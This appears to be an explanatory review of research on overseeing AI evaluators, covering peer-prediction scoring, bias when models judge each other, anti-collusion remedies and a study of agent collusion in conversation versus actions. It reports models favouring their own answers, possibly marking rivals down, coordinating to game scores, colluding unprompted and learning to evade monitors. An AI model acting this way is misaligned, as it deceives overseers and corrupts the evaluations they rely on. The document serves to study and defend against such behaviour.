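AI judges can prefer a polished false report to a plain true one. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) asked a model whether two reports seemed to describe the same source, rather than which report was better. This method is a form of peer prediction.

Suppose two evaluators each report on 100 AI systems. The overseer shows a judge some pairs of reports about the same system and some pairs about different systems. If the judge recognises 90% of the first kind and 80% of the second, the score is

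0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7.

If both evaluators submit boilerplate, the judge can only guess, and the score is about zero. An evaluator that distorts its report can't expect to increase the true amount of information it shares with an honest evaluator's report, because distortion can remove genuine links between the two reports but can't add any. As with other forms of peer prediction, evaluators can still game the score by coordinating.

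Robertson and Koyejo tested the method on ten sets of translations, summaries and reviews of scientific papers. For each set, they told AI models to follow about 30 strategies. Some strategies produced faithful work, some kept the content but changed the style, and others distorted the content or involved little effort. On average, the scores for good-faith and problematic work differed by 5.2 standard deviations. When the same judging model had to choose the better response without seeing the original text, it preferred the problematic work in three of the ten sets.

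The method was much less accurate on individual cases. For translations and summaries, a pair of faithful responses outscored a pair containing a problematic one 70–77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For reviews of scientific papers, the figure was 54%. Judging a company's safety practices is probably more like reviewing a paper than summarising a news story, so this weakness matters for AI evaluation.

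The researchers also made superficial changes to the responses, such as changing capitalization or adding padding. On one set of summaries, the new method's accuracy fell from 77% to 71–76%, while judges that compared quality with access to the original text were 54–67% accurate. But the changes also raised the new method's raw scores slightly, so a high score alone doesn't prove that a report is faithful.

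Robertson and Koyejo didn't test an evaluator that pads its report with accurate but useless details to increase the overlap. The method would do little against a bribe to delete one dangerous finding, since a judge could still easily recognise which system the report describes. It is better suited to catching evaluators that skip the work.

### When models judge themselves and each other

In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models wrote 420 questions, and each answered all of them and scored every answer from 1 to 10. The models did the scoring under three arrangements, which varied whether the judges saw the models' names and whether the answers appeared in random order. Each arrangement produced 55,440 scores for other models' answers.

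Most models gave their own answers higher scores than the other models did. Showing the models' names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. The model whose answer always appeared first scored 0.39 points higher than it did when the order was random. These effects can occur without any intent to cheat, but they could change which system passes a test with a fixed threshold. An overseer should hide the names, shuffle the answers and ignore any score a model gives itself.

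With those precautions, scores from other models can be informative. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, scores from other models had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for models' scores of their own answers. On a set of mathematics problems, the correlation for scores from other models was 0.87.

Agreement with a human was weaker on the questions the models had written. One researcher rated 540 answers, and the correlation with the models' scores was 0.52. Eleven of the answers the researcher examined accepted a false premise about a conference, which illustrates how models can make the same mistake without colluding. Margalit and colleagues warn that judges may agree only because they share an error.

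Even when the overseer ignores self-scores, a model can still cheat by marking its rivals down to improve its own rank. The models in this study had no training or instructions to do that. If developers began to train models to win such rankings, the overseer could have each model judge only systems it doesn't compete with.

### How far human remedies carry over

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) divides the human remedies for collusion into penalties, leniency, monitoring, market design and governance.

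*Penalties* can take the form of lower training rewards, fewer tools or exclusion from a system. In a simulation by Chica and others, pricing programs learned to keep prices high without any agreement. A large enough penalty for charging more than the market average almost eliminated this behavior. That penalty was easy to apply because prices are visible. When several AI evaluators produce a false report together, it can be hard to tell which of them caused it, or whether any of them intended it.

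Penalties also need a stable target. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer that replaces a banned "Model A" with "Model A.1", which differs by 1%, to escape Model A's record. An overseer can prevent this by attaching the record and the fine to the company that operates the model. In the invented example, that company would lose the 20 million however many times it renamed its evaluator.

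*Leniency* rewards the first member of a group to confess, as the Traitor's contract does. The truck maker MAN avoided a European fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a cartel it belonged to. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving immunity to the first AI agent that reports a collusive pattern and hands over its logs, with smaller benefits for later reports. They also suggest adding agents whose only job is to report collusion. But members race to confess only if each fears that another will go first. Ten copies of one model facing the same choice may all confess or all stay silent.

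Monitoring AI evaluators looks easier than monitoring human ones, because an overseer can record everything a model reads and writes. In public procurement, software already searches bids for suspicious patterns and passes the worst cases to investigators. But useful cooperation can look like collusion, and models may learn to avoid the patterns the monitor looks for. A monitor that is a copy of the evaluator may also miss what the evaluator misses.

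*Market design* changes the rules to make collusion harder to sustain. For example, sealed bids make it easier for a cartel member to undercut the others without immediate detection. Market design could work better for AI evaluators than for people. An overseer can start a fresh copy for every evaluation, with no memory of earlier ones and no contact with other evaluators, whereas human specialists in a small field all know each other. New competitors also disrupt cartels. When a fourth mobile operator entered the French market in 2012, it pushed the other three into offering cheaper brands. Adding more copies of an existing model would not have that effect.

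*Governance* covers outside observers, signed declarations and staff rotation. A model's declaration of independence would mean little, but a person who signs for its work can lose a job or a licence. Ghanem and Al-Bander require a named human, with the authority to refuse, to issue every audit opinion. Regularly replacing a model with a fresh copy would keep ties to the developer's staff from building up, but the new copy would have the same weaknesses, so the overseer would need to rotate between different models.

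### Collusion in words and in actions

An overseer that records everything AI evaluators write to each other still has to decide what counts as collusion. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave groups of AI agents shared tasks, such as dividing up software work or arranging patient transfers between hospitals. It used another model to check the agents' conversations for signs of collusion, and separately calculated how far their actions fell short of a good result for the whole group.

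The two measures often disagreed. In what Nakamura and colleagues call *collusion on paper*, agents planned to collude but often did not act collusively. In other cases, the agents' conversation looked innocent but their actions favoured a few of them. Suppose a group can earn 100 points by cooperating fully. If two agents discuss a plot and the group still earns 99, the plot has done almost no damage. The overseer has more reason to worry if the group earns 70, even when the agents discuss nothing suspicious.

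Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models in groups where two agents could talk privately. Most showed some tendency to collude, even though nobody had told them to. The line between collusion and ordinary teamwork is unclear, however. In one private message quoted in the paper, for example, an agent suggests dividing up the jobs to avoid duplication. A poor result doesn't prove collusion either, since the agents may just have done the task badly.

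Measuring actions requires knowing what a good result would have been. The researchers could calculate this because they had designed the tasks. In AI evaluation, planted cases and honest re-checks provide this knowledge. If two AI evaluators both miss a planted flaw, the overseer knows it can't count their reports as two independent confirmations, whether or not they agreed to miss it. The overseer can then replace one of them with a different kind of checker before trying to find out why both missed the flaw.
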